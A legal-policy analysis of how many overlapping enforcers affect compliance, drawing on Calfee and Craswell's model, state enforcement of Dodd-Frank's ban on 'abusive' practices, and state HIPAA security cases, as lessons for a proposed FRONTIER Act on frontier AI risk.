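In the settlement example, the developer does more than courts would probably require, but uncertainty can also lead companies to do too little. Calfee and Craswell's *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985) shows when each happens. In its main model, a company chooses how risky its conduct will be, and a court decides afterwards how much risk the law allowed. A company that exceeded the limit pays for all the harm that such conduct can be expected to cause, and one that stayed within it pays nothing.

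A company deciding whether to take slightly more care has two things to consider. It might escape liability anyway, in which case it gets nothing back for the harm it prevents. But extra care also makes liability less likely, so it might save the company from paying for any harm at all. The sign of the following expression, taken at the level of risk that is best for society, shows which consideration is stronger:

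[1 − *F*] × *L*′ − *F*′ × *L*

Here *F* is the chance of liability, *L* is the expected harm, and *F*′ and *L*′ are the rates at which they rise with risk. The company takes too little care if the result is positive and too much if it is negative.

Suppose a company is already taking the ideal level of precaution, with expected harm of $100 million and a 50 percent chance of liability. One more precaution would cost $1 million and prevent $1 million of expected harm. If it also lowers the chance of liability by 2 percentage points, the company saves $0.5 million because there is less harm to pay for and $2 million because it is less likely to have to pay. The total saving of $2.5 million exceeds the cost, so the company takes the precaution and goes past the ideal level. If the precaution lowers the chance of liability by only 0.2 points, the total saving is $0.7 million, which is less than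 the cost, and the company has a reason to do less than it should.

Calfee and Craswell also showed that companies may take too much or too little care even if courts are as likely to be too lenient as too strict. Risk aversion strengthens the tendency to take too much. Too little care is most likely when the ideal level of care leaves very little expected harm. A low chance of catastrophe doesn't by itself put frontier AI in that category, because a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a $1 trillion disaster is $100 million of expected harm.

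Penalties under the FRONTIER Act don't depend on the size of the harm, so they are closer to the fixed fines that Calfee and Craswell considered separately. With a fixed fine, the incentive to take more care depends on how much it reduces the chance of being fined. That reduction depends heavily on the number of enforcers. In the fifty-state illustration, a developer that raises its mitigation from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the chance that any given state will object from 50 to 40 percent, but the chance that at least one state will object stays very close to 100 percent. Almost all of the reduction in that second chance comes at the top of the scale, where going from 0.95 to 1 lowers it from 92 percent to zero.

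Having many enforcers could push developers toward either full mitigation or none. Suppose mitigation is measured from 0 to 1 and its cost rises with the square of the level, so full mitigation costs $100 million and half costs $25 million. A developer that falls short of even one enforcer's demand pays a single fixed fine. If the fine is $150 million, the cheapest level is 0.75 with one enforcer and 1 with fifty. If the fine is $80 million, the cheapest level is 0.4 with one enforcer and 0 with fifty, because full mitigation costs more than the fine and anything less would almost certainly bring the fine anyway.

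Real developers have other reasons to make their models safe, and a state could ask for an injunction as well as money. Still, adding enforcers doesn't always make a company more cautious, because it can convince the company that partial effort is wasted.

States with limited resources may soften this effect by ignoring small shortfalls. Baker and Raskolnikov (2017), in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, note that enforcers often concentrate on the worst violations, which are easier to prove and may bring larger recoveries. A developer at 0.9 might then have little to fear from a state that demands 0.95. But uncertainty still hurts companies even then, because a company gets no reward for far exceeding a law that turns out to be lenient, while its violation looks worse if the law turns out to be strict. This helps explain Baker and Raskolnikov's observation that large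 companies will accept less favorable rules as long as the rules are clear.

Vagueness also has benefits. Suppose that one developer can reduce risk cheaply and another only at great expense, and that no enforcer can tell which is which. A fixed rule requires the same of both. A vague standard gives the developer with low costs a reason to do more, because it can cheaply gain extra protection against a lawsuit. With a single enforcer, the two developers would take different levels of precaution, as they should. With fifty enforcers, much of this benefit could disappear, because each developer would tend either to take nearly every precaution or to give up.

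Calfee and Craswell suggest correcting too much or too little care by adjusting either the penalty or the standard. A single agency can try to do that. An attorney general who thought developers had become too cautious could relax the office's reading of the standard, but this would change nothing as long as another state kept to a stricter one.

### The case for redundant enforcers

The discussion so far treats strictness mainly as a drawback, which makes sense only if the federal reading was about right, and it may not have been. Suppose the proper level of mitigation is 0.8 and a lax agency demands 0.3. Developers would fall short by 0.5 if the agency were the only enforcer, but might overshoot by 0.18 if fifty states also enforced the rule. When the risk is a catastrophe, overshooting could easily be less harmful than falling short.

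In *Redundant Public-Private Enforcement*, Clopton (2016) used ideas about backup systems from engineering and public administration to defend overlapping enforcement. Clopton argued that overlap can compensate for an enforcer's errors, lack of resources or information, and failure to pursue the public's interests. The argument concerned private plaintiffs who overlap with public agencies, but most of it also applies to states. If a federal agency misses three in ten serious violations, and a state working independently also misses three in ten, only nine in a hundred escape both.

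Federal enforcement varies a great deal. Bornstein (2019) reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal laws against job discrimination, filed 403 lawsuits in fiscal year 2006 and 362 in 2007, but only 114 in 2016 and 201 in 2017. Those counts don't prove that more employers got away with discrimination, since the later cases could have been larger. But a victim who depended on the commission to sue was less likely to see it do so.

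Some of the variation is deliberate. Sant'Ambrogio (2018), in *Private Enforcement in Administrative Courts*, argues that presidents increasingly use their control over public enforcement to roll back laws they can't get Congress to repeal, and that a greater variety of enforcers makes this harder. His argument is about private parties, but elected state attorneys general seem at least as well placed to resist such rollbacks, because the President cannot fire them.

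Backup enforcers raise more false alarms as well as catching more real violations. If each enforcer wrongly sues a compliant developer 1 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of fifty wrongly sues is about 39 percent. Courts would dismiss some of those suits, but judging by the settlement calculation, developers would probably pay to end others. Making the enforcers more alike would reduce the false alarms, but it would also make them miss the same violations. Attorneys general who all read the law as the federal agency does would add lawyers and money but would not correct the agency's mistakes.

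Clopton argues that how much enforcement should overlap depends on the problem lawmakers want to solve. If they worry that an enforcer will miss good cases, they can let others sue but should be wary of duplicate suits. If they worry that an enforcer will settle for too little, a second suit over the same conduct may be useful, as long as any amount already paid is deducted from the new penalty. The FRONTIER Act deals with duplication between the federal government and a state, but not between two states. A developer sued by two states could argue that it owes at most $1 million a day for a violation, however many states sue, and the bill doesn't settle whether that is right.

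## What have states done with their power under the Dodd-Frank Act?

The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, bans "unfair, deceptive, or abusive" practices in consumer finance. Federal law had long banned unfair and deceptive practices, but a general ban on abusive ones was new. Since July 2011, a federal agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), and every state have been able to sue over these practices. If having many enforcers leads to conflicting interpretations of vague words, that should have happened to "abusive". States have applied the word to very different practices, but the clearest changes in how it is interpreted have come from the CFPB.

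### Who can sue whom

The states' power comes from section 1042, which lets a state attorney general sue in a federal or state court in that state to enforce Title X, the part of the Act on consumer finance, and the Bureau's regulations under it. State financial regulators can also sue companies that their state has licensed or otherwise authorized to do business. Territories and federally recognized tribes count as states. A state must notify the Bureau of its case, and the Bureau can then join it.

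Government enforcers can sue mortgage lenders, payday lenders, debt collectors, student loan companies and their service providers under the ban on abusive practices. Consumers cannot sue under the ban, so only these enforcers can bring the cases that define "abusive".

National banks are an exception: a state attorney general can sue them only for breaking a regulation that the Bureau has issued under Title X, not for breaking Title X itself. If a national bank sells customers an account they don't understand, a state cannot use section 1042 to argue that the practice is abusive unless the Bureau has written a regulation against it. Federal authorities therefore decide what "abusive" means for these banks.

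For other lenders, section 1042 gave many attorneys general powers that their own legislatures had not. Totten (2013) lists the gaps in state law in *Credit Reform and the States*, the first sustained study of the states' role under the Act. Colorado and Indiana banned only specific deceptive acts, so a new deceptive practice could be legal until the legislature banned it. Michigan's supreme court had read the state's consumer protection act as exempting any industry that the state regulates or licenses. The federal penalties were also much higher than those in many states. They ran up to $5,000 per violation per day, or $1 million if the company knew it was breaking the law.

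### How the Act defines "abusive"

A practice is abusive if it "materially interferes" with a consumer's ability to understand a term or condition of a financial product. It is also abusive if it takes "unreasonable advantage" of any of the following:

- the consumer's lack of understanding of the product's material risks, costs or conditions
- the consumer's inability to protect their own interests in choosing or using the product
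- the consumer's reasonable reliance on the company to act in their interests

Under the Act, an unfair practice must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The definition of "abusive" mentions neither injury nor benefits.

Suppose a lender's product saves 90 customers $50 each but costs another 10, who misunderstood it, $200 each. The benefits total $4,500 and the losses $2,000, so the product would probably not be unfair. It could still be abusive if the lender profits from the 10 customers' confusion, depending on whether the lender's advantage is "unreasonable", a term the Act does not define.

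By 2013 the Bureau had done little more than repeat the statutory definition. Totten expected the definition's meaning to depend on how the Bureau, and probably the attorneys general, enforced it. He suggested using it against "steering", in which a lender directs customers to a worse deal than they could get. For example, a student lender might not tell a borrower that they may qualify for a cheaper federal loan.

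### The first cases, in New York and Illinois

New York's financial regulator, Benjamin Lawsky, brought one of the first section 1042 cases in 2014. He accused Condor Capital, which lent to car buyers with poor credit, of hiding from customers that it owed them money. The company settled within the year and agreed to repay them. Almost any enforcer would object to a lender that secretly kept its customers' money, so the case did little to clarify the limits of what counts as "abusive."

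Illinois's attorney general used the Dodd-Frank Act's ban on abusive practices against Westwood College, a for-profit college that he or she accused of steering students into expensive loans for courses that did not lead to jobs. As Chopra and Frotman explain in *State Enforcement as a Federal Legislative Tool*, Illinois law already banned unfair and deceptive practices, which covered the college's false claims about its costs and results. The federal ban let the state also argue that Westwood had exploited the trust of students who reasonably relied on admissions and financial aid staff to act in their interests.

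Westwood argued that the ban was unconstitutionally vague. In September 2014, a federal district court rejected that argument and held that the state had alleged enough to support its claims of unfair and abusive practices. The court was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so it assumed that the allegations were true. Westwood settled in 2015 and forgave $15 million in loans, so no court decided whether it had broken the law.

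Illinois's reading could apply well beyond for-profit colleges. Admissions staff at these colleges are partly salespeople, and one might expect students to know that. If it is reasonable to rely on them, it may also be reasonable to rely on the employee who arranges loans at a car dealership. The court did not say where such reliance stops being reasonable.

### Pennsylvania's case against Navient

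In January 2017, the Bureau sued Navient, one of the country's largest student loan companies. Pennsylvania sued it that October over much of the same conduct. Both said Navient had steered struggling borrowers into forbearance, which pauses payments while interest builds up, when income-based payment plans would have served many of them better.

Navient argued that Pennsylvania could not bring its own case while the Bureau's was under way. In 2020 the federal appeals court for the region, the Third Circuit, disagreed, and held that the Act permits concurrent state claims because "nothing in the statutory framework suggests otherwise". (The FRONTIER Act would instead pause the state's case.)

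The two cases settled for very different amounts. Pennsylvania's attorney general and 38 others settled in January 2022 for $1.85 billion, mostly in canceled private loans. The Bureau settled in September 2024 for $120 million and a ban on the company servicing most federal student loans. The states' settlement also covered claims about risky private loans, and canceling debt that borrowers were unlikely to repay costs a company much less than the debt's face value, so the difference in amounts doesn't show that the states and the Bureau read the law differently. Because both cases settled, no court decided whether steering borrowers into forbearance is abusive.

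### How often states have used section 1042

Chopra and Frotman counted about fifty state actions under section 1042 by late 2024, but they did not explain how they found the cases. Chopra was the Bureau's director and Frotman its general counsel, so they were not neutral observers.

| | State actions under section 1042 |
|---|---|
| Total | about 50 |
| Brought together with the Bureau | 15 |
| Involving all fifty states | 2 |
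| Involving several states, but not all | 7 |
| Claiming only unfair, deceptive or abusive practices | 24 |
| Claiming only breaches of other federal consumer finance laws | 13 |
| Claiming both | 13 |
| Including a claim of abusive practices | more than a third |
| Litigated to a decision | more than a third |

The Bureau had filed about 350 actions by January 2024, or seven for every state action. States still acted much more often than they had under earlier laws. Totten cites a study that found only nine state uses of three older federal powers over credit reports, high-cost mortgages and kickbacks in real estate.

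All fifty states have taken part in section 1042 cases, as Chopra and Frotman stress, but only because every state joined two cases against mortgage companies. Just twenty-three states had taken part in any other section 1042 case, so more than half had never used the power outside those two.

Attorneys general may have good reasons not to use the power. They know their own statutes and courts better than federal ones, and Chopra and Frotman acknowledge a perception that state judges defer more to state officials. An attorney general who can win under state law gains little by also arguing over the meaning of a new federal term.

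The term "abusive" appears in at least seventeen of the cases, or little more than one a year nationwide. These cases vary widely. California used the term against Volkswagen in 2016, and Minnesota used it in 2024 against Chadwick Banken, who sold homes on installment contracts. Minnesota alleged that he presented some contracts as compliant with Islamic law and used his Muslim customers' beliefs to charge them more than other customers.

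### The Bureau's changes of position

While states slowly added cases, the Bureau changed its public position on "abusive" four times in a little over five years.

| Date | What the Bureau did |
|---|---|
| January 2020 | Adopted a policy of calling practices abusive only if their harms outweigh their benefits |
| March 2021 | Rescinded that policy |
| May 2022 | Issued a rule giving a broad reading of the states' power under section 1042 |
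| April 2023 | Issued a new policy statement with a broad reading of "abusive" |
| May 2025 | Withdrew both the 2022 rule and the 2023 statement |

Congress had included the weighing of harms and benefits only in the definition of "unfair", but the 2020 statement brought it into decisions about abusive practices. The Bureau would probably not have brought an abusiveness claim over the product that saves 90 customers money and costs 10 confused ones. The Bureau also said it would generally not seek certain kinds of monetary relief from companies that had tried in good faith to comply. Formally, the statement described which cases the Bureau would bring, not what "abusive" meant. But a company reading it could reasonably have concluded that a practice with large enough benefits was not abusive.

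The Biden administration's Bureau rescinded the statement because it conflicted with the Bureau's duty to enforce the law, according to *CFPB Rescinds Abusiveness Policy Statement* (2021), a summary by the bankers' trade group ICBA. The Bureau's 2023 replacement emphasized whether consumers understood a product and whether they reasonably relied on the company. *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, from the trade group America's Credit Unions, describes this as a broad interpretation. The second Trump administration withdrew the 2023 statement on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents.

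Policy statements are easy to reverse because an agency can issue or withdraw them without public comment. A regulation takes longer to issue and would have done more to get the states to follow one reading. Totten had pointed out that the Bureau could use regulations to rule out readings it thought too broad. But the Bureau can also reverse a regulation. In 2017 it adopted one that treated it as unfair and abusive to make payday loans without checking whether borrowers could repay them, and in 2020 it revoked that part.

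### The fight over how far state power reaches

The rule in CFPB's *Authority of States to Enforce the Consumer Financial Protection Act of 2010* (2022) took three positions on the reach of section 1042, not on the meaning of "abusive". Under new leadership, the Bureau rejected all three in the Federal Register (2025).

The 2022 rule first said that states can enforce every federal consumer finance law, not only the ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices. Section 1042 lets states enforce the "provisions of this title". One of those provisions makes it illegal for a finance company to violate any other federal consumer finance law, including eighteen that the Act lists by name. A state can therefore enforce all of those laws by enforcing that provision. Totten had made the same argument in 2013.

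The Bureau replied in 2025 that this reading would make the words "this title" pointless, and that Congress would have said so explicitly if it had wanted states to enforce everything. In *Even As States Step Up, They Can't Fully Fill CFPB's Shoes*, Smith and Bartholomew (2025) similarly doubt that Congress would have hidden so large a power in two words. They are lawyers at Covington & Burling, a firm that represents companies. Totten's reading seems closer to the text, because the provision is part of the title. A federal district court accepted that reading in 2024, when it let Pennsylvania use section 1042 to enforce the Truth in Lending Act against the lender Mariner Finance.

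The second dispute was about businesses that Congress had put partly or wholly beyond the Bureau's reach, such as car dealers. In 2022 the Bureau concluded that most of these limits do not bind states, because they mention only the Bureau, while one also mentions the states. In 2025 it called this a "strained reading" and pointed out that the Bureau could not use its right to join a state's lawsuit if the company was outside the Bureau's authority. If the 2022 position is correct, a state can challenge a car dealer's practice as abusive even though the Bureau cannot.

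Finally, the 2022 rule said states can sue a company while the Bureau is suing it, as the Third Circuit had held in the Navient case. The 2025 notice says the Act contemplates joint cases, not parallel ones, and does not mention the Third Circuit's ruling. A federal magistrate judge in Texas had also allowed a parallel state case in October 2024. In that case, Texas's Republican attorney general, Ken Paxton, was suing the land developer Colony Ridge, partly under a federal land sales law that section 1042 let him enforce.

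The 2025 notice does not bind state attorneys general, as a law firm points out in Mondaq's *CFPB Narrows State Enforcement Powers by Rescinding 2022 Interpretative Rule*. But companies can cite it against them in court as an official federal interpretation of the law.

### State cases since the Bureau cut back

The Bureau sued Capital One in January 2025 over the interest the bank paid on savings accounts, then dropped the case in February. In April, the Bureau wrote in an internal memo that it would shift resources away from enforcement that states could do. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued Capital One in May, filing what Smith and Bartholomew call "effectively a carbon copy" of the Bureau's case.

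New York took over the case the Bureau had dropped, so it could differ from the Bureau without reading the law in a new way. Dropping the case doesn't prove the Bureau had changed its mind about the law, since an agency can abandon a case it still thinks it could win. Capital One's main business is a national bank, so New York could not have used section 1042 to accuse the bank itself of breaking the statutory ban.

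States can enforce the law independently, but they also depend on the Bureau. In December 2025, a group of states sued over the acting director's refusal to request money for the agency. According to the Michigan Attorney General's *Attorney General Nessel Sues Trump Administration to Defend Critical Consumer Protection Efforts* (2025), states rely on the consumer complaints that the Bureau collects and shares. Without this data, an attorney general may find it harder to identify whom to sue.

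In March 2026, thirteen attorneys general from both parties began the largest test since the cutbacks by suing OneMain Financial, a lender whose customers mostly have poor credit. They said the company had slipped insurance and membership plans into loans, sometimes after borrowers had refused them, and had charged interest on the cost. ClaimDepot, a consumer news site, reports in *Thirteen States Sue OneMain Financial Over Loan Add-Ons* that the complaint has twenty counts and accuses the company of deceptive, unfair and abusive practices.

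The Bureau had already reached a settlement with OneMain over similar products in 2023, in which the company agreed to repay customers $10 million and pay $10 million in penalties. OneMain says that settlement "fully resolved" the matter and that the states are trying to relitigate it. Gordon and Ulle (2026) write in *State AGs Sue OneMain Financial Over Deceptive Loan Add-Ons* that the states' case appears to be broader, challenging the whole sales model, including how employees present the products, how the company adds their cost to loans, and how it rewards employees for selling them.

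This may be the best example of states reading the ban more broadly than the Bureau did. If the Bureau thought in 2023 that OneMain could keep its sales model and fix the details, the states now disagree with it about what the law requires. But a settlement rarely shows which practices an enforcer considered legal, and the Bureau may have thought the whole model illegal and settled for less to avoid a trial. Alternatively, the states may have evidence of later conduct.

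### The case for state enforcement and the objections

Chopra and Frotman argue that the states have made consumer protection far more complete. Their best evidence is cases that federal officials might have missed or brought later. Tennessee and Kentucky sued a solar panel company that operated in only part of the country. Minnesota relied on knowledge of a local community in its case against Banken. Section 1042 also filled gaps in state law, such as New York's lack of a ban on unfair practices. Chopra and Frotman suggest that Congress could use the same model for artificial intelligence.

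These examples show what states can add, but not the drawbacks. Chopra and Frotman don't estimate how much companies spent defending against weak cases or whether any lender withdrew a useful product. They argue that state cases make the law clearer by giving courts more chances to interpret it. Their main example for the term "abusive" is the Westwood ruling, which held that one extreme set of allegations was enough to start a case, so a company with a less extreme sales practice would have learned little from it.

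Totten's argument is more cautious. He expected extra enforcers, local knowledge and new legal theories to bring benefits, but listed excessive enforcement, duplicated expense and less uniform federal law as likely drawbacks. He thought the Act had safeguards against these, including the special treatment of national banks and the Bureau's power to join state cases and write regulations. The Bureau's powers are safeguards only if it has the will and the staff to use them, so a weakened Bureau supervises the states less while leaving them more work to do.

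Companies have objected since 2010 that "abusive" is too vague. The objection failed as a constitutional argument in the Westwood case, but it remains a reasonable complaint about policy, because a lender cannot tell in advance how much advantage is "unreasonable". Smith and Bartholomew add that leaving enforcement to the states will probably make it inconsistent, because each state can reach only conduct with some connection to it, so consumers in some states would have an active enforcer and others would not. States would then differ in how actively they enforce the law, not in how they interpret it.

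### Have states read "abusive" differently?

It is hard to find two states that have taken opposite positions on what "abusive" means. Illinois said that Westwood exploited its students' trust, and Minnesota said that Banken exploited his customers' faith. Both arguments fit the statutory definition and are consistent with each other.

The closest thing to a direct comparison between states involves the Pennsylvania Higher Education Assistance Agency, which managed federal student loans. Massachusetts sued it in 2017 and New York in 2019, both over its handling of a loan forgiveness program for public servants. In Chopra and Frotman's account, both states called its conduct unfair, and New York also called it abusive. This difference is weak evidence that the states disagreed, because New York's own law then banned only deception, which gave its attorney general a special reason to use every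 federal claim available. Massachusetts also did not concede that a claim of abusiveness would fail by leaving it out.

Some states have tied their own laws to the federal term "abusive." California's definition copies the federal one, and the state requires its courts to interpret the two consistently. New York has now banned unfair and abusive practices too. In *Bipartisan Enforcement Is Rising in Consumer Finance*, the law firm Hudson Cook traces that change to recommendations the Bureau made in the last days of the Biden administration. So some of the states that now differ from the Bureau may be following its earlier leadership rather than developing their own readings, in which case they would agree with one another but not with the current Bureau.

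The lack of visible conflict may also be due to how few cases there have been. States disagree openly only if they take positions on similar conduct, which rarely happens with little more than one "abusive" case a year. And in fifteen of the roughly fifty section 1042 cases, the state sued alongside the Bureau, so it had little opportunity to offer its own interpretation of the law.

Courts have not settled the hardest questions about the meaning of "abusive" either. More than a third of the cases reached some decision, but the important rulings in Navient and Mariner were about the states' power to sue. The Westwood ruling addressed "abusive" directly, but only at the start of the case. It left open whether a practice that helps most customers can be abusive and when it is reasonable to trust a salesperson. If the OneMain case goes to trial, the court might have to answer both questions.

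## How have states read the duty to secure health data under HIPAA?

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) governs how American hospitals, insurers and their contractors handle medical information. Its Security Rule, a federal regulation from 2003, requires them to assess the risks to electronic patient records and reduce those risks to a "reasonable and appropriate" level. Of the duties states can already enforce, this is probably the closest to a duty to assess and mitigate AI risk.

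States have mostly enforced this duty after large data breaches, and their settlements have come to require much the same security measures. The sharpest inconsistency on record is between two decisions by one federal agency, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS).

### What the 2009 amendment allows

The 2009 economic stimulus law let state attorneys general enforce HIPAA. Under the amendment, which appears in the Social Security Administration's *General Penalty for Failure to Comply with Requirements and Standards*, an attorney general can sue in federal court over a violation that has harmed or threatens the state's residents. As under the FRONTIER Act, the state must notify the federal government, here HHS, which can join the case and appeal. A state cannot start a suit over a violation while HHS has its own action pending over it.

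HIPAA's penalties are much smaller than the FRONTIER Act's. Under HIPAA, a state can recover up to $100 per violation, and no more than $25,000 a year for all violations of the same requirement. HHS can impose up to $50,000 per violation and $1.5 million a year in the worst cases, before adjustment for inflation. A company that broke four HIPAA requirements throughout a year would owe a state at most $100,000, while a single year-long violation of the FRONTIER Act could cost $365 million.

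The caps are so low that companies have little reason to accept a state's doubtful reading of HIPAA just to avoid a HIPAA penalty. But the amendment leaves attorneys general free to use state law as well, and they usually do. Most of the money in the large settlements is probably for state-law claims, so the size of a settlement is a poor measure of how seriously the state took the HIPAA violation.

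HHS also chose not to regulate how states use the power. *HIPAA Final Rule*, an article on HIPAA.com, quotes HHS as saying "we are not issuing regulations" on the subject. Instead, HHS trained the states' lawyers. It planned sessions in Dallas, Atlanta, Washington and San Francisco, according to the law blog Inside Privacy, and later put the materials online. The training gave attorneys general a common starting point, but they did not have to follow it. By June 2012, four states (Connecticut, Indiana, Minnesota and Vermont) had used the power, according to *HHS Makes HIPAA Training Materials Available to State Attorneys General* (Dissent, 2012).

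### The duty to assess and reduce risk

The Security Rule's central requirements are short. eCFR's *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information* requires an organization to conduct an "accurate and thorough" assessment of the risks to its electronic patient records, and then to adopt measures "sufficient to reduce risks and vulnerabilities to a reasonable and appropriate level". When choosing measures, the organization must consider its size and capabilities, its technical systems, the cost of the measures, and the probability and seriousness of the risks.

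The rule then sets more specific requirements, many of which it labels "required" or "addressable". Giving each user a unique name or number is required. Encryption is addressable, so an organization must adopt it if doing so is reasonable and appropriate. Otherwise, the organization must document why not and use an equivalent alternative if that would be reasonable. A two-doctor clinic and a national insurer could therefore both comply with very different safeguards.

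HHS deliberately left the rule open. It explained in its commentary that the organizations the rule covered differed too much in technology, size, resources and risk for it to dictate one solution. It also wanted them to be able to adopt new technology without waiting for a new regulation. Both reasons apply to frontier AI, but the first applies less well because there are only a few leading developers, and they resemble one another more than hospitals do.

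HIPAA is less similar to the FRONTIER Act in what states can enforce. A state can sue a hospital under HIPAA for inadequate protections, but the bill mostly prevents states from suing on that ground.

Data breaches are also common, and security experts have learned from thousands of them which precautions work. Nobody has comparable experience of AI catastrophes. An attorney general can also use a breach to decide whom to investigate. HHS's audits in 2016 and 2017 found that 94 percent of the health organizations it examined had failed to manage their risks adequately, so an enforcer could have accused almost any of them, but states have mostly sued organizations that lost data. An attorney general acting before an AI disaster would have to choose a target some other way, perhaps from incident reports or audits.

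### The first cases, in Connecticut and Minnesota

Connecticut brought the first state case under HIPAA in January 2010, against the insurer Health Net. A disk drive had disappeared from the company's office in Shelton in May 2009. It held medical and financial records of about 1.5 million people, roughly half a million of them in Connecticut. The state also accused Health Net of taking six months to notify the authorities.

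The company settled that July for $250,000, which *Attorney General Announces Health Net Settlement Involving Massive Security Breach* (Connecticut Attorney General's Office, 2010) describes as statutory damages. It would owe another $500,000 if anyone turned out to have used the data illegally. It also agreed to improve its "systems controls", management and training, though the public announcement gave little detail about how. That November, Connecticut fined Health Net a further $375,000 over the same drive, the Hunton Privacy Blog (2010) reported.

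Minnesota went further in 2012. A thief had taken an unencrypted laptop that an employee of Accretive Health, which collected debts for hospitals, left in a rental car. It held information on about 23,500 patients. Attorney General Lori Swanson sued under HIPAA and under Minnesota's laws on health records, debt collection and consumer protection. Accretive settled for $2.5 million and a two-year ban from operating in the state, after which it could return only if the attorney general agreed to the terms (Hunton Privacy Blog, 2012).

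The ban was far harsher than anything in the Connecticut settlement, but much of the case was about how Accretive collected debts from patients, so the ban doesn't show that Minnesota read the Security Rule more strictly. The 2009 changes to HIPAA made contractors directly liable, and Minnesota used that liability before HHS did. The law firm Foley & Lardner's *Minnesota Attorney General Reaches First Settlement With Business Associate Under HITECH Act* calls the case the first enforcement action against a contractor under those changes.

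### When states and HHS penalize the same breach

The first HIPAA lawsuit by a group of states began in December 2018 against Medical Informatics Engineering, an Indiana company that made web-based medical record software. Hackers had stolen the records of more than 3.9 million people from the company in May 2015. Twelve states sued in federal court in Indiana, and four more joined later, according to the Arizona Attorney General's Office.

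The states alleged that the hackers got in through generic accounts with easily guessed names and passwords. The company had kept those accounts even after a security test identified them as high-risk. It took 19 days to notice the intrusion and six months to finish notifying the victims. The complaint listed eight HIPAA failures, including the lack of a thorough risk analysis, unique user names, regular reviews of system activity, and encryption (Thomson Reuters' *Consent Judgment Entered in HIPAA Enforcement Action by State Attorneys General*). Most of these failures match a specific line in the Security Rule, so the states had little need to argue about what "reasonable and appropriate" means.

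Medical Informatics Engineering agreed to pay the states $900,000 without admitting liability. HHS had settled with the company for $100,000 a month earlier, and both settlements became public on May 23, 2019, according to Fader's *Data Breach Leads to $1 Million in Settlements for IN Company*. HHS and the states both thought the company had analyzed its risks badly. HHS ordered a risk analysis and a plan to reduce whatever risks it found, according to NetSec.news' *Medical Informatics Engineering Settles HIPAA Violation Cases for $1 Million*, while the states also specified the technology the company had to use.

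Two health insurers had larger breaches. One was Premera Blue Cross, which agreed in 2019 to pay 30 states $10 million after a hacker had access to data on more than 10.4 million people for almost a year (Alaska Department of Law, *Attorney General reaches settlement with Premera over data breach*, 2019). HHS settled with Premera the following year for $6.85 million.

Anthem's breach exposed the data of 78.8 million people. After paying HHS $16 million, the company settled in 2020 with a group of 42 states and the District of Columbia for $39.5 million (Connecticut Attorney General's Office, *Connecticut Leads $39.5 Million Multistate Settlement Over 2014 Anthem Data Breach*, 2020). California settled separately for $8.69 million (the law firm Willkie, *Anthem to pay nearly $50 million to settle multistate AG action*, 2020).

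The states collected more than HHS in all three cases, but HIPAA's penalties can hardly explain why. Connecticut's share of the Anthem money was $3.8 million, and it would have had to reach HIPAA's $25,000 yearly cap 152 times to recover that much. In the Premera case, Washington filed the settlement in a county court, according to Shoreline Area News' *Attorney General's suit against Premera ends in $10 million nationwide settlement* (2019), but the HIPAA amendment authorizes suits only in federal court. The state presumably based the order on its own consumer protection law and used HIPAA to help define what Premera should have done.

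HIPAA bars a new state suit only while a federal action over the same violation is pending, so Anthem still had to pay the states after paying HHS. The FRONTIER Act's bar could continue after the federal case ends.

### The cases of 2026

In October 2026, New York and Connecticut settled with Boston Children's Health Physicians, a network of pediatricians, and its technology contractor, XTIUM, over a 2024 breach that exposed the records of about 825,000 New Yorkers. The two companies agreed to pay New York $2.1 million and Connecticut $540,000, according to *Pediatric health network, vendor to pay New York $2.1 million* (2026). Law360's *NY, Conn. Secure $2.7M Deal Over Health Network Data Breach* reports that the states accused the companies of lacking "common" security measures. That standard could come from state law as easily as from HIPAA. It is also close to the FRONTIER Act's phrase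 "widely-accepted" practices.

Three weeks later, Connecticut, Michigan, New Jersey and New York settled with subsidiaries of Perry Johnson, a medical transcription business. *Medical services company settles with 4 states over 2023 hack* (Smalley, 2026) describes how a hacker used an employee's login to take data on more than 13 million people. The company's software recorded the hacker's movements, but nobody had configured it to alert the security team. The company eventually learned of the theft from the hackers. It will pay $300,000, and another $9.7 million if it fails to make the required improvements.

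Measured by settlement payments, enforcement is very uneven, but the states differ in how strictly they enforce the duty, not in how they read it. New York's share of the pediatric settlement comes to about $2.55 for each New Yorker affected, while Perry Johnson's immediate payment comes to about 2 cents for each of the 13 million people affected. Some of those people live outside the four states, so the gap is smaller than it looks. Perry Johnson may also be a special case because it might not survive a large penalty.

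HHS still enforces the duty itself, too. In June 2026, HHS (2026) announced a settlement with the employee benefit plans of the retailer Spencer Gifts after a ransomware investigation.

### Do the required measures converge?

The table compares what three groups of states required with what HHS required of Medical Informatics Engineering. The Anthem terms come from a summary on JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' articles. Multi-factor authentication means asking users for a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to their phone. A dash means published summaries of the settlement do not list the measure.

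| Measure | Security Rule | Medical Informatics, 16 states (2019) | Anthem, states (2020) | Perry Johnson, 4 states (2026) | Medical Informatics, HHS (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis | Required | Yearly | Regular | Yearly | Yes |
| Multi-factor authentication | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes | Yes | — |
| Encryption | Addressable | — | Yes | Yes | — |
| Password management | Addressable | Yes | — | Yes | — |
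| Monitoring of systems | Required | Yes | Yes | — | — |
| Assessment by outsiders | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes, for three years | — | — |

The three state lists overlap a good deal. All include regular risk analysis and multi-factor authentication, even though the breaches happened at different kinds of companies and the settlements span seven years. Premera's terms were broadly similar. It had to map where it kept patient data and send Washington reports from an outside security expert, according to the consulting firm DisputeSoft.

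The lists are limited evidence of agreement among fifty states. Connecticut took part in all three settlements in the table and led the one with Anthem, so it could reuse its own terms. The lists may show only that a few offices agree and the rest don't object.

Whether the states went beyond the Security Rule depends on how one reads it. The rule never mentions multi-factor authentication, but it does require an organization to verify that users are who they claim to be. If attackers now usually enter hospital networks with stolen passwords, an attorney general can reasonably apply the existing text to that fact and argue that a password alone no longer reduces the risk to an appropriate level.

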